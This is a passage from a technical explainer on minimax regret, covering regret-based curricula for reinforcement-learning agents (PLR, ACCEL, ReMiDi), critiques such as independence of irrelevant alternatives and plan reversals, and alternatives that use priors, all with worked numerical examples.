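The researchers compared random training with two replay methods. A version of prioritised level replay (PLR) stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret, and ACCEL also edits stored mazes to make similar ones. In the corner mazes, agents trained with either method reached the cheese when only 1% of the mazes drawn were revealing. When ACCEL could use the exact best reward for each maze, it worked well in all three types of maze even at the lowest positive share tested, one in 100,000.

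The regret-based runs took about twice as long because they had to score extra mazes. The extra time does not seem to explain their advantage, since in the dish mazes, random training with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods did with 200 million.

The trained agents still fell short of the second theorem. Each method that had to estimate regret failed once revealing mazes became rare enough, because an adversary can't replay a maze it has never drawn. In a further test, ACCEL avoided this failure when its edits could move the cheese, even if the original training mix had no revealing mazes. Some agents also could not handle particular cheese positions.

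The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than random training when it lacked the exact best reward for each maze. It used the highest reward any attempt had earned in a maze as the benchmark, but an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance when chests are scarce. These revealing mazes therefore appeared to have little regret, so the adversary did not select them.

The theorem also assumes that the simulator can produce the revealing environments and that the reward in them is correct. If the developer's reward were wrong in those rare environments, training on them would reinforce the error.

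### When agents tie on maximum regret

The second theorem is weaker when the agent can't see everything, because some regret is then unavoidable. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that this regret can stop an agent from learning tasks it could master.

In one example, some training environments are T-shaped mazes with the goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. The agent earns 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away from it, but it cannot tell where the goal is. Its best option is to guess, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. The other environments are ordinary mazes, where the highest reward is 0.9 and failing gives a regret of at most 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes therefore has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so both policies are minimax-regret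 policies.

An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and stop choosing ordinary mazes. Random training avoids this problem if it includes enough ordinary mazes, since solving them raises the average reward.

Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that breaks such ties:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and record which environments the adversary uses against it.
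2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those environments.
3. Minimise the maximum regret over the remaining environments by changing only what the agent does in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every environment.

The overall maximum regret never rises, and the greatest regret in the remaining environments falls or stays the same at each round. Regret in the remaining environments may not fall as far as it could, because the agent must act as before whenever a new environment looks the same as an earlier one.

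One test of ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess then earns −9.7 on average, compared with 10 for the correct lever, so its regret is 19.7. The greatest possible regret when the answer is visible is only 2. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers and produced an agent that chose roughly at random even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent did as well as PLR's when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

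In a robotics test, a simulated robot had to walk in some environments and guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty in others. The four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi then scored 257 for walking, while the one trained with PLR scored −50. ReMiDi also scored higher with three other body shapes.

The researchers designed these tests to have unavoidable regret, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise in each environment, and this may be impractical to obtain outside simple simulations.

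Regret does not distinguish a missed benefit from harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this objection to any measure based on the best achievable performance, and propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 20 in an environment where the best policy would earn 100 and the reward without an agent would be 10. Its regret is 80, but the reward is 10 higher than it would have been without the agent. In a second environment, the agent earns 30, the best policy would earn 100, and the reward without an agent would be 90. Its regret is only 70, but the reward is 60 lower than it would have been without the agent. An adversary looking for the highest regret would choose the first environment, although the agent does harm only in the second.

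### Errors in estimating regret

PAIRED underestimates regret if the antagonist is far from the best policy. It can also overestimate regret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which an adversary that could apply forces to both agents appeared to tell them apart, pushing the protagonist harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their rewards then partly reflected unequal treatment. The researchers did not fully establish how the adversary distinguished the agents.

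*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) estimates regret by subtracting the average of two agents' rewards from the higher of the two. The estimate always equals half the gap between the rewards, so it is zero when both agents fail, even if the task is solvable.

Replay methods commonly use one of two other estimates of regret. The first is the highest reward that any attempt has earned in an environment minus the reward the agent predicts it will earn. The second averages how much better the agent does than it predicted, ignoring the times it does worse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the second is biased because it relies on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

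Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation tasks. Neither reliably picked out tasks the agent could solve only some of the time, and agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. Training worked well when the researchers instead used the failure rate on tasks known to be solvable, which is a close substitute for true regret. This suggests that the problem was the estimates, not the aim of reducing regret.

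Instead of regret, their own method scores each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A task that the agent solves half the time gets the highest score, 0.25. A task it solves 10% of the time scores only 0.09, although its regret is 0.9 if success gives a reward of 1. Agents trained this way did better on their worst tasks than agents trained with the regret-based methods, but the method does not aim at minimax regret and is not guaranteed to reach it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score.

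Other researchers have tried to improve the regret estimate. *TRACED* (2025) adds the agent's error in predicting what will happen next. Mead and colleagues use the difference between the highest reward the agent predicts during an attempt and the reward it then earns. If the agent expects 0.2 at the start, expects 0.8 after finding a key, and then earns nothing, the estimated regret is 0.8.

They tested this on mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent must first find a key. Few random mazes are like this. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the usual estimates but much better with the new one. The p(1 − p) score also did poorly. Combining the new estimate with an adversary that builds the maze as the agent explores it gave the best results, but took about four times as long to train as the replay methods.

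An agent can also be too optimistic about an unsolvable maze, which would make its estimated regret too high. Mead and colleagues therefore set the estimate to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This keeps unsolvable mazes out of training, but it also excludes solvable mazes where the agent has always failed, which are often the ones where its true regret is greatest.

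## How an added option can reverse the choice

A policy's regret depends on the best policy available, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. This can change the planner's choice even if the planner would never use the added option. The three calling schemes are an example, with values of 30 for S, 100p for X and 20 + 58p for Y.

| Schemes available | Best value at p = 0 | Best value at p = 1 | Maximum regret of S | Maximum regret of X | Maximum regret of Y | Choice |
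|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 20 | 100 | – | 20 | 22 | X |
| S, X and Y | 30 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 22 | Y |

Adding S raises the benchmark at p = 0 from 20 to 30. X earns nothing there, so its maximum regret also rises from 20 to 30. Y's regret at p = 0 rises by 10 too, but its maximum regret stays the same because it occurs at p = 1. The planner therefore switches from X to Y, even though S has by far the highest maximum regret.

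A planner who can randomise changes the probabilities instead of switching outright. With only X and Y available, the best mix gives X a probability of 0.52. Adding S lowers this to 0.29, even though the new mix does not include S.

The effect depends on how much S guarantees. The planner would choose X if S guaranteed less than 22, Y if it guaranteed between 22 and 60, and S if it guaranteed more than 60. A midpoint planner would choose X unless S guaranteed more than 50, and would then choose S.

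### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, in a passage that *Econometrics For Decision Making* quotes in full. Chernoff imagined a planner who chooses the third of four strategies but would switch to the second if the fourth became unavailable, and considered this a "very serious" fault.

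Expected reward and maximin reward both satisfy the condition because they score each option using only its own values. At the midpoint, X earns 50 and Y earns 49 whether or not S is available. Their lowest values, 0 and 20, don't depend on S either. S may rank above both, but adding it can't change which of the two ranks higher.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if an option is strictly the best in at least one of a finite list of settings, it can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a specially designed new option. For example, suppose scheme T's earnings fall steadily from 95 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, while scheme Z's rise steadily from −10 at p = 0 to 120 at p = 1. Z's earnings might be negative at p = 0 because unwanted calls drive mothers away.

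| Scheme added to S, X and Y | Maximum regret of S | Maximum regret of X | Maximum regret of Y | Maximum regret of added scheme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 22 | – | Y |
| T | 70 | 95 | 75 | 100 | S |
| Z | 90 | 30 | 42 | 40 | X |

An added option raises the benchmark wherever it beats all the existing options, which counts against those that do badly there. Adding T therefore favours the safe scheme, and adding Z favours the bold one.

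*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives a similar example. A delivery robot has dropped a box of cupcakes and does not know whether it has broken one or ten. It can carry on, go back or stop to check. Checking has a maximum regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the others. If the robot could also take a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the maximum regret of checking would rise to 14,999. Carrying on would then be the best choice, because its maximum regret would still be 10,000.

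Comparing options in pairs can even produce a cycle. Suppose J is worth 2 in each of three settings, K is worth 4, 1 and 1, and L is worth 3, 3 and 0. K beats J by 2 in one setting and loses by 1 in the other two, so the planner prefers K to J. For the same reason, the planner prefers L to K and J to L.

Pairwise choices can't form a cycle if value is linear in the parameters and each parameter has its own interval. Minimax regret then selects whichever of two options has the higher value at the midpoints of the intervals, and these values put all the options in a single order. Adding a third option can still reverse a choice in such problems, as it does with the calling schemes.

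### Is the reversal irrational?

Chernoff's objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A rational ranking of two options does not depend on whether a third is available.
2. The ranking by maximum regret does depend on this.
3. Therefore, the ranking by maximum regret is not rational.

The calling schemes prove the second premise, so the dispute is about the first. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that Chernoff gave no reason for it beyond introspection, although some modern decision theorists, such as Ken Binmore, agree with it. One reason to accept it is that adding S does not change what X or Y would do for the mothers. With or without S, Y produces 20 thousand more weeks of listening than X if p = 0, and X produces 22 thousand more than Y if p = 1.

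Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that a condition like this can't be judged without the context of the decision. For instance, the list of options may be evidence. If a colleague proposed S because the new calls had failed in a pilot, the planner would have a reason to expect a low p and to prefer Y. But the planner should then change the interval for p. In the example, the choice reverses even though the interval stays the same, so this reply does not explain the reversal.

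Another reply is that adding an option changes what the planner could have achieved. Without S, the most anyone could have earned at p = 0 is 20, so choosing X would miss an opportunity worth 20. Adding S raises that to 30. This is a good reason to change the choice if the planner is answerable for missed opportunities, for example to a funder who will compare the results with the best available scheme. It is less convincing if the planner cares only about how much the mothers listen, because the missed opportunity makes no difference to them.

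Charles Manski argued in 2011 that what matters is whether violating the condition reduces welfare. When there is a single minimax-regret choice, no other option is at least as good in every setting and better in some. A planner who switches from X to Y is therefore not choosing an option that is worse for every value of p. This answers the objection that the reversal is certain to lose reward. However, no option beats S in this way either, so the argument does not show that Y is the right choice when S is available and X is the right choice when it is not.

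Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition. An added option can change the ranking only if it is strictly better than all the others in at least one setting, because otherwise the benchmark stays the same. A scheme that guaranteed 15 would therefore not affect the choice between X and Y. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior version of one option makes people more likely to choose that option. S is not such a decoy, because it is the best scheme whenever p is below 0.172.

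### Which conditions single out minimax regret

Milnor began the study of which conditions a criterion must satisfy to be minimax regret in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag extended his 1954 results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006).

Two of the conditions prevent the planner from giving some settings more weight than others. Under symmetry, renaming the settings makes no difference, and under column duplication, neither does splitting one setting into two identical ones.

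Maximising expected reward violates symmetry if the probabilities are unequal and column duplication if they are equal. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, X earns 50 on average and Y earns 49. If the planner then splits p = 0 into a wet year and a dry year and gives all three settings equal probability, the averages become 33.3 for X and 39.3 for Y. The choice changes from X to Y although the planner has learned nothing.

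A third condition concerns rewards that the planner can't affect. Suppose a donor promises 80 thousand extra weeks of listening if p = 0, whichever scheme the planner chooses. The lowest values become 30 for S, 80 for X and 78 for Y, so a maximin-reward planner switches from S to X. The regrets do not change, because each scheme's reward at p = 0 and the benchmark there both rise by 80. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this condition bonus invariance. Puppe and Schlag use a related condition, independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same if there is some chance that the same outcome will replace every option.

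| Criterion | Other options don't affect the ranking | Unavoidable bonuses don't affect the choice | No weights on settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |

Puppe and Schlag's theorem assumes that the ranges of possible rewards in different settings overlap. It considers criteria that satisfy symmetry, column duplication and four other conditions: the criterion must rank the options in each set completely and consistently, rank an option higher if it is better in every setting, have no sudden jumps in its ranking, and never rank a coin toss between two equally good options below either of them. Maximin reward is the only such criterion that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of independence. Minimax regret is the only one that also satisfies full independence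 and the weaker condition on added options.

Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for any rule that combines regrets from different settings into a single score. If there are at least three options and the rule is continuous, never gives an option a better score for higher regret, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be equivalent to maximising expected reward under some set of probabilities.

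The choice can reverse because a third option can add the same amount to the regrets of two others in any one setting. The ranking of those two is certain to stay the same only if the rule adds up the regrets with fixed weights. With equal weights on p = 0 and p = 1, adding S raises X's average regret from 10 to 15 and Y's from 11 to 16, so X still ranks ahead of Y.

Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives conditions for a general model in which the planner dislikes regret and judges some settings more likely than others. Minimax regret over a set of priors is a special case. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* uses Hayashi's model to support criteria based on squared regret.

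*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) combines several of these models and treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the planner has no single prior. Its conditions apply to the options chosen from each set and do not assume a single ranking of all options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that regret requires this set-by-set approach because no fixed ranking can reproduce the choices. In its example, a player is indifferent among three actions, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed.

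These theorems show what a planner must give up under each criterion, but not which condition matters least. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight desirable properties and found that no commonly used criterion satisfies all of them. A criterion that applies minimax regret repeatedly does, but only for certain kinds of problem.

### Plans that the planner abandons midway

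Options often disappear as a plan goes ahead. Suppose the health programme must decide in January whether to commit to S or buy equipment for the new calls. If it buys the equipment, it chooses between X and Y in June. Nobody learns anything about p between January and June.

In January all three schemes are possible. X has a maximum regret of 30 and Y has the lowest of the three, so the planner buys the equipment and intends to use Y. By June, S is no longer available. The maximum regrets are now 20 for X and 22 for Y, so the planner uses X instead.

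Halpern and Leung illustrate the same problem with a diner who is allergic to either basil or MSG but does not know which. The plan with the lowest maximum regret is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice, which is safe but dull. Once there, the diner can no longer choose Italian food. The maximum regret is now 3 for the rice and 2 for a stir-fry containing MSG, so the diner orders the stir-fry.

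A planner who foresees the change can rule out plans they would not carry out. In January, the programme's planner would compare S with X, since buying the equipment leads to X. X has the lower maximum regret, 30 compared with 70, so the planner would still buy the equipment. To achieve the 22 that Y offers, the planner would have to make a binding commitment to Y in January.

Another solution is to keep S in the comparison after it is no longer available. The maximum regrets in June would then still be 30 and 22, and the planner would use Y as intended. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that this always prevents such reversals if the planner learns nothing new along the way.

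They use it to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The values below fit their conditions:

| Plan | Value if hard | Value if easy | Maximum regret on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Play both days | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The student plays on the first day and plans to study on the second. On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible, so the student compares only the two remaining plans. Studying has a maximum regret of 4 and playing has 2, so the student plays again. If the student kept the lost option in the comparison, the maximum regret would still be 7 for studying and 9 for playing, and the student would study.

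This solution makes the choice depend on options that are no longer available. Two planners could face the same choice between X and Y in June, with the same information, yet choose differently because only one of them could have had S in January. Critics who object to minimax regret because an available but unused option can affect the choice are likely to object even more to this.

New information can make someone change a plan even if the options stay the same. Suppose a trial will test the new treatment from the earlier example on one patient. Its cure rate is unknown, while the existing treatment cures 50% of patients. The minimax-regret rule is to adopt the new treatment if the patient recovers and reject it otherwise. The maximum regret of this rule is 6.25 percentage points, which occurs when the new treatment's true cure rate is either 25% or 75%.

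If the trial patient recovers, the only cure rate ruled out is exactly zero. A planner who applied minimax regret again to the remaining range would give the new treatment to half of the patients, and would do the same if the trial patient did not recover. This plan ignores the trial result, and its maximum regret, assessed before the trial, is 25 points instead of 6.25.

Lim and Park show what the planner would have to believe to follow the original rule willingly. In this example, the least favourable prior makes cure rates of 25% and 75% equally likely. After one recovery, the probability that the cure rate is 75% rises to three-quarters, and adopting the treatment maximises expected reward. Lim and Park suggest that planners check whether they would find it reasonable to act on such probabilities after seeing the data. They also propose criteria that avoid the problem, but these require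 the planner to assign probabilities to the possible trial results.

A planner who maximises expected reward under a single prior, and updates it correctly, has no reason to abandon the plan in any of these cases. Under maximin reward, losing an unused option does not change the choice, but new information can also cause reversals. Halpern and Leung cite a 1993 result by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that, under a few basic assumptions, only planners who maximise expected utility avoid reversals. Minimax regret over a set of priors violates one of those assumptions, so it can avoid reversals too, but only if the set has a special structure that is often missing in practice.

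*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) examines how far choices can depend on the available options and still be consistent over time. According to Halpern and Leung, Hayashi found that if the comparison leaves out options that are no longer available, the planner must act on a single prior at every stage after the first.

These problems arise only when the planner recalculates. The guarantee calculated for the original policy holds if the planner follows that policy to the end, but it may not hold if a programme computes a new minimax-regret policy every week.

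### Choosing the comparison set

Because the benchmark depends on the options considered, planners who use minimax regret should state which options they compared and why. This matters most when the people proposing options have an interest in the result. Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start. They give an example with three projects, whose net costs simply add up. Negative numbers are savings:

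| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If only projects 1 and 2 are available, the minimax-regret choice is to build both, with a maximum regret of 1. Adding project 3 raises the saving from the best combination in scenario C from 2 to 4, and the maximum regret of building projects 1 and 2 rises to 3. The choice becomes project 2 alone, with a maximum regret of 2. The firm behind project 1 loses the work because of a project that nobody builds, and a rival could propose such a project to cause that loss.

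Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one, which makes the result harder to manipulate. The choice still depends on which other options are available. In the calling example, the planner would still choose X when only X and Y are available, but Y when all three are.

The result also depends on which choices are assessed together. In another of their examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario and save 4 in the other. Assessed separately, each has a maximum regret of 3 if it goes ahead and 4 if it does not, so the planner approves both. Assessed together, the maximum regret is 6 for building both, 8 for building neither and 4 for building only one. The planner therefore approves only one, although neither project affects the other's costs.

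A sensible starting point is to include exactly the options the planner could carry out. For ARMMAN, the benchmark should be the best use of about 1,000 calls a week. With a benchmark of 2,000 calls, regret would include the loss from having too few staff as well as the loss from not knowing how mothers respond.

The planner can then remove each unchosen option in turn and see whether the choice changes. Options that are never strictly the best can't affect it, so only the others need checking. In the calling example, removing S changes the choice from Y to X, so the case for Y depends on S being a real alternative. If the programme could not continue without the new calls, the planner should remove S and choose X.

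## Whether probabilities inside the interval should count

Minimax regret uses no prior, so a value inside the interval can decide the choice even if the planner considers it almost impossible. Maximising expected reward gives such a value little weight, but it requires a prior, and a planner who knows only an interval may have little evidence for one.

### Savage's case for a prior

The best-known argument that a rational planner needs a prior comes from Savage's 1954 book. Savage considers a person choosing between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. The person's preferences should meet several conditions, including these:

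- The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never form a cycle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome does not change which act the person prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all of his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single prior. We can infer that prior from the person's choices. Suppose a planner would rather win a prize if p exceeds 0.5 than have a 60% chance of the same prize, but would prefer a 70% chance to either. The planner is then acting as if the probability that p exceeds 0.5 is between 60% and 70%, and further comparisons would narrow this range.

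Sims (2001) criticises maximin reward over a set of priors in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, and sees no reason to advise policymakers to violate the sure-thing principle. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) describe a standard example of a violation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A cautious person may prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". Adding a prize for yellow to the first two bets turns "red" into "not blue" and "blue" into "not red", so under the sure-thing principle the preference should not reverse.

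Maximin reward produces this reversal, but minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair as equal. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of blue lies between 0 and 2/3, so in each pair, either bet's chance of winning could be as much as 1/3 lower than the other's.

Minimax regret instead violates the condition on cycles. In the earlier example with options J, K and L, a planner who compares two options at a time would pay 0.4 for each swap from J to K, K to L, and L back to J, losing 1.2 for certain. Comparing all three options from the start would prevent this, because their maximum regrets are equal, so no swap is worth paying for.

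### When unlikely settings decide the choice

Another argument for expected reward is that the maximum regret can depend on a setting nobody thinks likely. In the ten-step example, minimax regret favours the project even though the project beats the sure reward in only about 10% of settings under the independent prior. Opocher notes that the worst cases in theoretical work on policy choice are often implausible, and describes this as a drawback of assuming so little about the world.

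Lim and Park give the example of a medical trial in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. Under the minimax-regret rule for trials that assign treatments by coin toss, a treatment's score is its number of recoveries minus half the number of patients who received it. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule keeps the old treatment, even though its recovery rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%.

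The rule guards against the case in which a wrong choice is likely and has serious consequences. Under every least favourable prior for this problem, the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, whereas the trial's estimate is 44 points with a standard error below 2. Fair coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in simulations of 1,000 patients, Lim and Park found that less extreme conflicts with a standard test were fairly common when recovery rates were close to 0% or 100%.

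This problem arises because the planner chooses the rule before seeing the data. If the planner first calculated 95% confidence intervals from the trial, they would run from about 0.52 to 0.58 for the old treatment and from 0.95 to 1.00 for the new one. The new treatment would then have no regret anywhere in the intervals. Lim and Park propose this approach as one of their criteria for keeping a plan consistent with the choice after seeing the data, but the planner must decide how wide the confidence region should be.

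### When the planner would have to invent the prior

Savage's conditions require consistent choices but do not require the resulting probabilities to be accurate. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, someone certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every condition, and no evidence will change the zero probability they assign to harm. Gilboa and colleagues also give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine would prevent some deaths but might cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They argue that picking these probabilities arbitrarily and then acting as if they were known would be irrational.

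Manski adds that Savage's theorem is a way to interpret choices and does not prescribe them. Its probabilities summarise mathematically what someone would choose and need not describe the world. Manski recommends maximising expected reward when the planner has a credible prior, and using criteria such as minimax regret otherwise.

Assuming that all values are equally likely gives a result that depends on the units, as using the midpoint does. If every value of p from 0.1 to 1 is equally likely, the mean of p is 0.55 and the expected-reward policy for the three calling schemes is X. If every value from 1 to 10 calls per success is equally likely instead, the mean of p is 0.26 and the policy is Y. Minimax regret selects X on either scale, because the ends of the range describe the same two situations.

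More data usually reduces the influence of a prior, but not on outcomes that remain unobserved, like those of the 300 untraceable mothers in the earlier group of 1,000. If q is the share of them who resumed listening, the group's response rate is 0.35 + 0.3q. Suppose a planner must choose between calling this group and calling a second group whose response rate is known to be 0.45. A planner maximising the expected response rate would call the first group if the prior mean of q is above 1/3. A planner minimising maximum regret would call the first group whatever the prior, because that choice could lose at most 0.10 in response rate, compared with 0.20 for calling the second.

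In *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, Higbee (2023) chose minimax regret for a problem of this kind. An experiment in rural Kenya offered households an electricity connection at one of four prices. Higbee considered 15 possible prices and bounded demand at the untested ones by assuming that demand falls as the price rises, and more slowly at higher prices. The resulting policy offered more than 97% of the population a price the experiment had not tried. A prior over demand at those prices would still have had a substantial influence however many households had taken part.

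People with different priors can also all accept the guarantee that no other policy would beat the chosen one by more than its maximum regret. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves that this maximum is also the policy's highest expected regret under any prior. Opocher suggests thinking of maximum regret as the most a policymaker would owe if they had to compensate everyone for the harm caused by a wrong decision.

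For decisions based on trials, Manski shows that regret is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the loss from doing so. A 5% chance of choosing a treatment that cures 20 percentage points fewer patients has a regret of 1 point. A 40% chance of choosing one that cures 1 point fewer has a regret of 0.4 points. A standard hypothesis test limits the probability of one type of error, regardless of the size of the loss.

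### The endpoints are a judgement too

A planner who avoids a prior still has to decide where each interval ends. With p between 0 and 1, the maximum regret is 30 for X and 22 for Y. If the planner raises the lower end to 0.2, Y is the best scheme at that end, with a value of 31.6, while X earns 20. The maximum regret of X falls to 11.6 and that of Y stays at 22, so the planner switches from Y to X. This switch happens once the lower end passes 0.08, so a disagreement about whether p could be as low as 0.07 would be enough to change the policy.

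Using a confidence interval does not settle the matter, because the planner must choose the confidence level. Suppose the new style of call works in 5 out of 10 tests. Exact binomial intervals give these results:

| Confidence level | Interval for p | Maximum regret of S | Maximum regret of X | Maximum regret of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 to 0.78 | 47.8 | 10.7 | 12.7 | X |
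| 95% | 0.19 to 0.81 | 51.3 | 12.1 | 14.1 | X |
| 99% | 0.13 to 0.87 | 57.2 | 17.2 | 16.6 | Y |

The 99% interval includes values of p at which S is the best scheme, which counts against X. An expected-reward planner who began by treating all values of p as equally likely would have a mean of 0.5 after the tests and would choose X, without needing a confidence level.

With only two options, minimax regret is less sensitive to the confidence level. The rule in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* depends on the midpoint of the interval, so widening the interval equally at both ends does not change the result. Moving one end by 0.1 has the same effect as moving a plug-in estimate by 0.05.

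Manski accepts that the set of possible settings is subjective, but argues that it should rest on data and plausible theory. Some studies tie this set explicitly to beliefs. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) limit how strongly hidden factors such as motivation could have affected who joined a job-training programme, and let policymakers set the limit according to their prior beliefs. When they ignored hidden factors, the recommended policy was to train nearly everyone. As they allowed for stronger hidden factors, the recommended group became smaller, with more education and lower previous earnings. They judged policies by worst-case welfare rather than regret, but the question of whether probabilities inside the bounds should count would arise under either criterion.

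They also suggest making the limit less arbitrary by leaving out each observed characteristic in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of joining change. When the size of the set is uncertain, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (2026)* instead compares a decision's worst-case cost at each possible size with the lowest worst-case cost possible at that size.

The planner may also leave out the most important uncertainty. Sims complains that work on monetary policy guarded against small errors in a model's coefficients while assuming answers to larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. A small maximum regret would offer little protection if those assumptions were wrong.

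### Positions between the two criteria

A planner can use some information about probabilities without committing to a single prior. One method is to list all the priors that seem reasonable and minimise the largest expected regret over that list. If Q is the set of priors and E_q is the average under a prior q, the planner solves

min over π of max over q in Q of E_q[V*(w) − V(π, w)]

Minimising the largest expected regret over a set Q of priors gives the expected-reward policy if Q contains one prior, and the minimax-regret policy if Q contains every possible prior. Halpern and Leung also weight each prior, so that expected regret under a doubtful prior counts for less.

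*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification (2024)* uses this method to choose treatments. All the priors in the set assign the same probabilities to what a study can reveal, but they may differ on the rest. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems (2025)* works through a case in which the effect among the people studied is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The effect in the population to be treated may differ from this by up to 2 in either direction, and no probabilities are assigned to the difference. The planner sees only a noisy estimate of the effect among the people studied.

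If the effect in the study is 0.5, treatment could gain as much as 2.5 or lose as much as 1.5. Treating with probability 2.5/4, or 62.5%, balances the two possible regrets. If the effect is −0.5, the same reasoning gives 37.5%. A rule whose treatment probabilities average to these values over the noise has a largest expected regret of 0.94, compared with 1.25 for ignoring the study and tossing a coin, and about 1.04 for always following the sign of the estimate.

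A second method limits how many parameters can take extreme values at once. *Robust Algorithms for TSP and Steiner Tree (2020)* describes a version by Bertsimas and Sim for networks, in which at most k links have their highest cost and the rest have their lowest. They minimise the highest total cost, but a planner can apply the same limit to regret:

min over π of max over w in W_k of [V*(w) − V(π, w)]

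where W_k contains the settings with at most k parameters at their highest cost and the rest at their lowest.

Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which always takes 36 minutes, or a route of ten short roads that take 3 minutes each, or 5 if there is a delay. If every road could be slow at once, the short roads could take up to 14 minutes longer than the motorway, while the motorway could take at most 6 minutes longer than the short roads, so minimax regret selects the motorway. If at most four roads could be slow, the short roads could take only 2 minutes longer, so minimax regret would select them. The choice changes when the limit reaches six roads. If each road had an independent 10% chance of delay, six or more delays would occur on about one journey in 7,000. But if one storm could slow every road, a limit of four would leave out the main danger.

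The third method maximises expected reward under a prior but puts a cap, c, on regret:

max over π of E[V(π, w)], subject to V*(w) − V(π, w) ≤ c for every w in W

In the calling example with a prior mean of 0.5, X earns 50 on average and has a maximum regret of 30. If maximum regret is capped at 20, the best policy chooses X or Y with equal probability and earns 49.5 on average. The planner gives up 1% of the expected reward to reduce the maximum regret by a third. If the prior mean were 0.8, the same cap would lower the expected reward from 80 to 73.2, and the planner might prefer a higher cap.

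Snyder and Daskin (2006), in *Stochastic p-Robust Location Problems*, choose facility locations that minimise expected cost while keeping the cost in each scenario within a set percentage of the lowest possible for that scenario. *Integration demand response aggregator and wind power aggregators with generation units (2023)* puts a similar limit on lost profit for companies trading in electricity markets.

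Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed an early version of this method in statistics. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes (2026)* recounts their result that a cap on the worst case is equivalent to giving the prior a weight of 1 − ε and letting nature choose the distribution for the remaining ε. Applied to regret, the planner minimises

(1 − ε) × expected regret + ε × maximum regret

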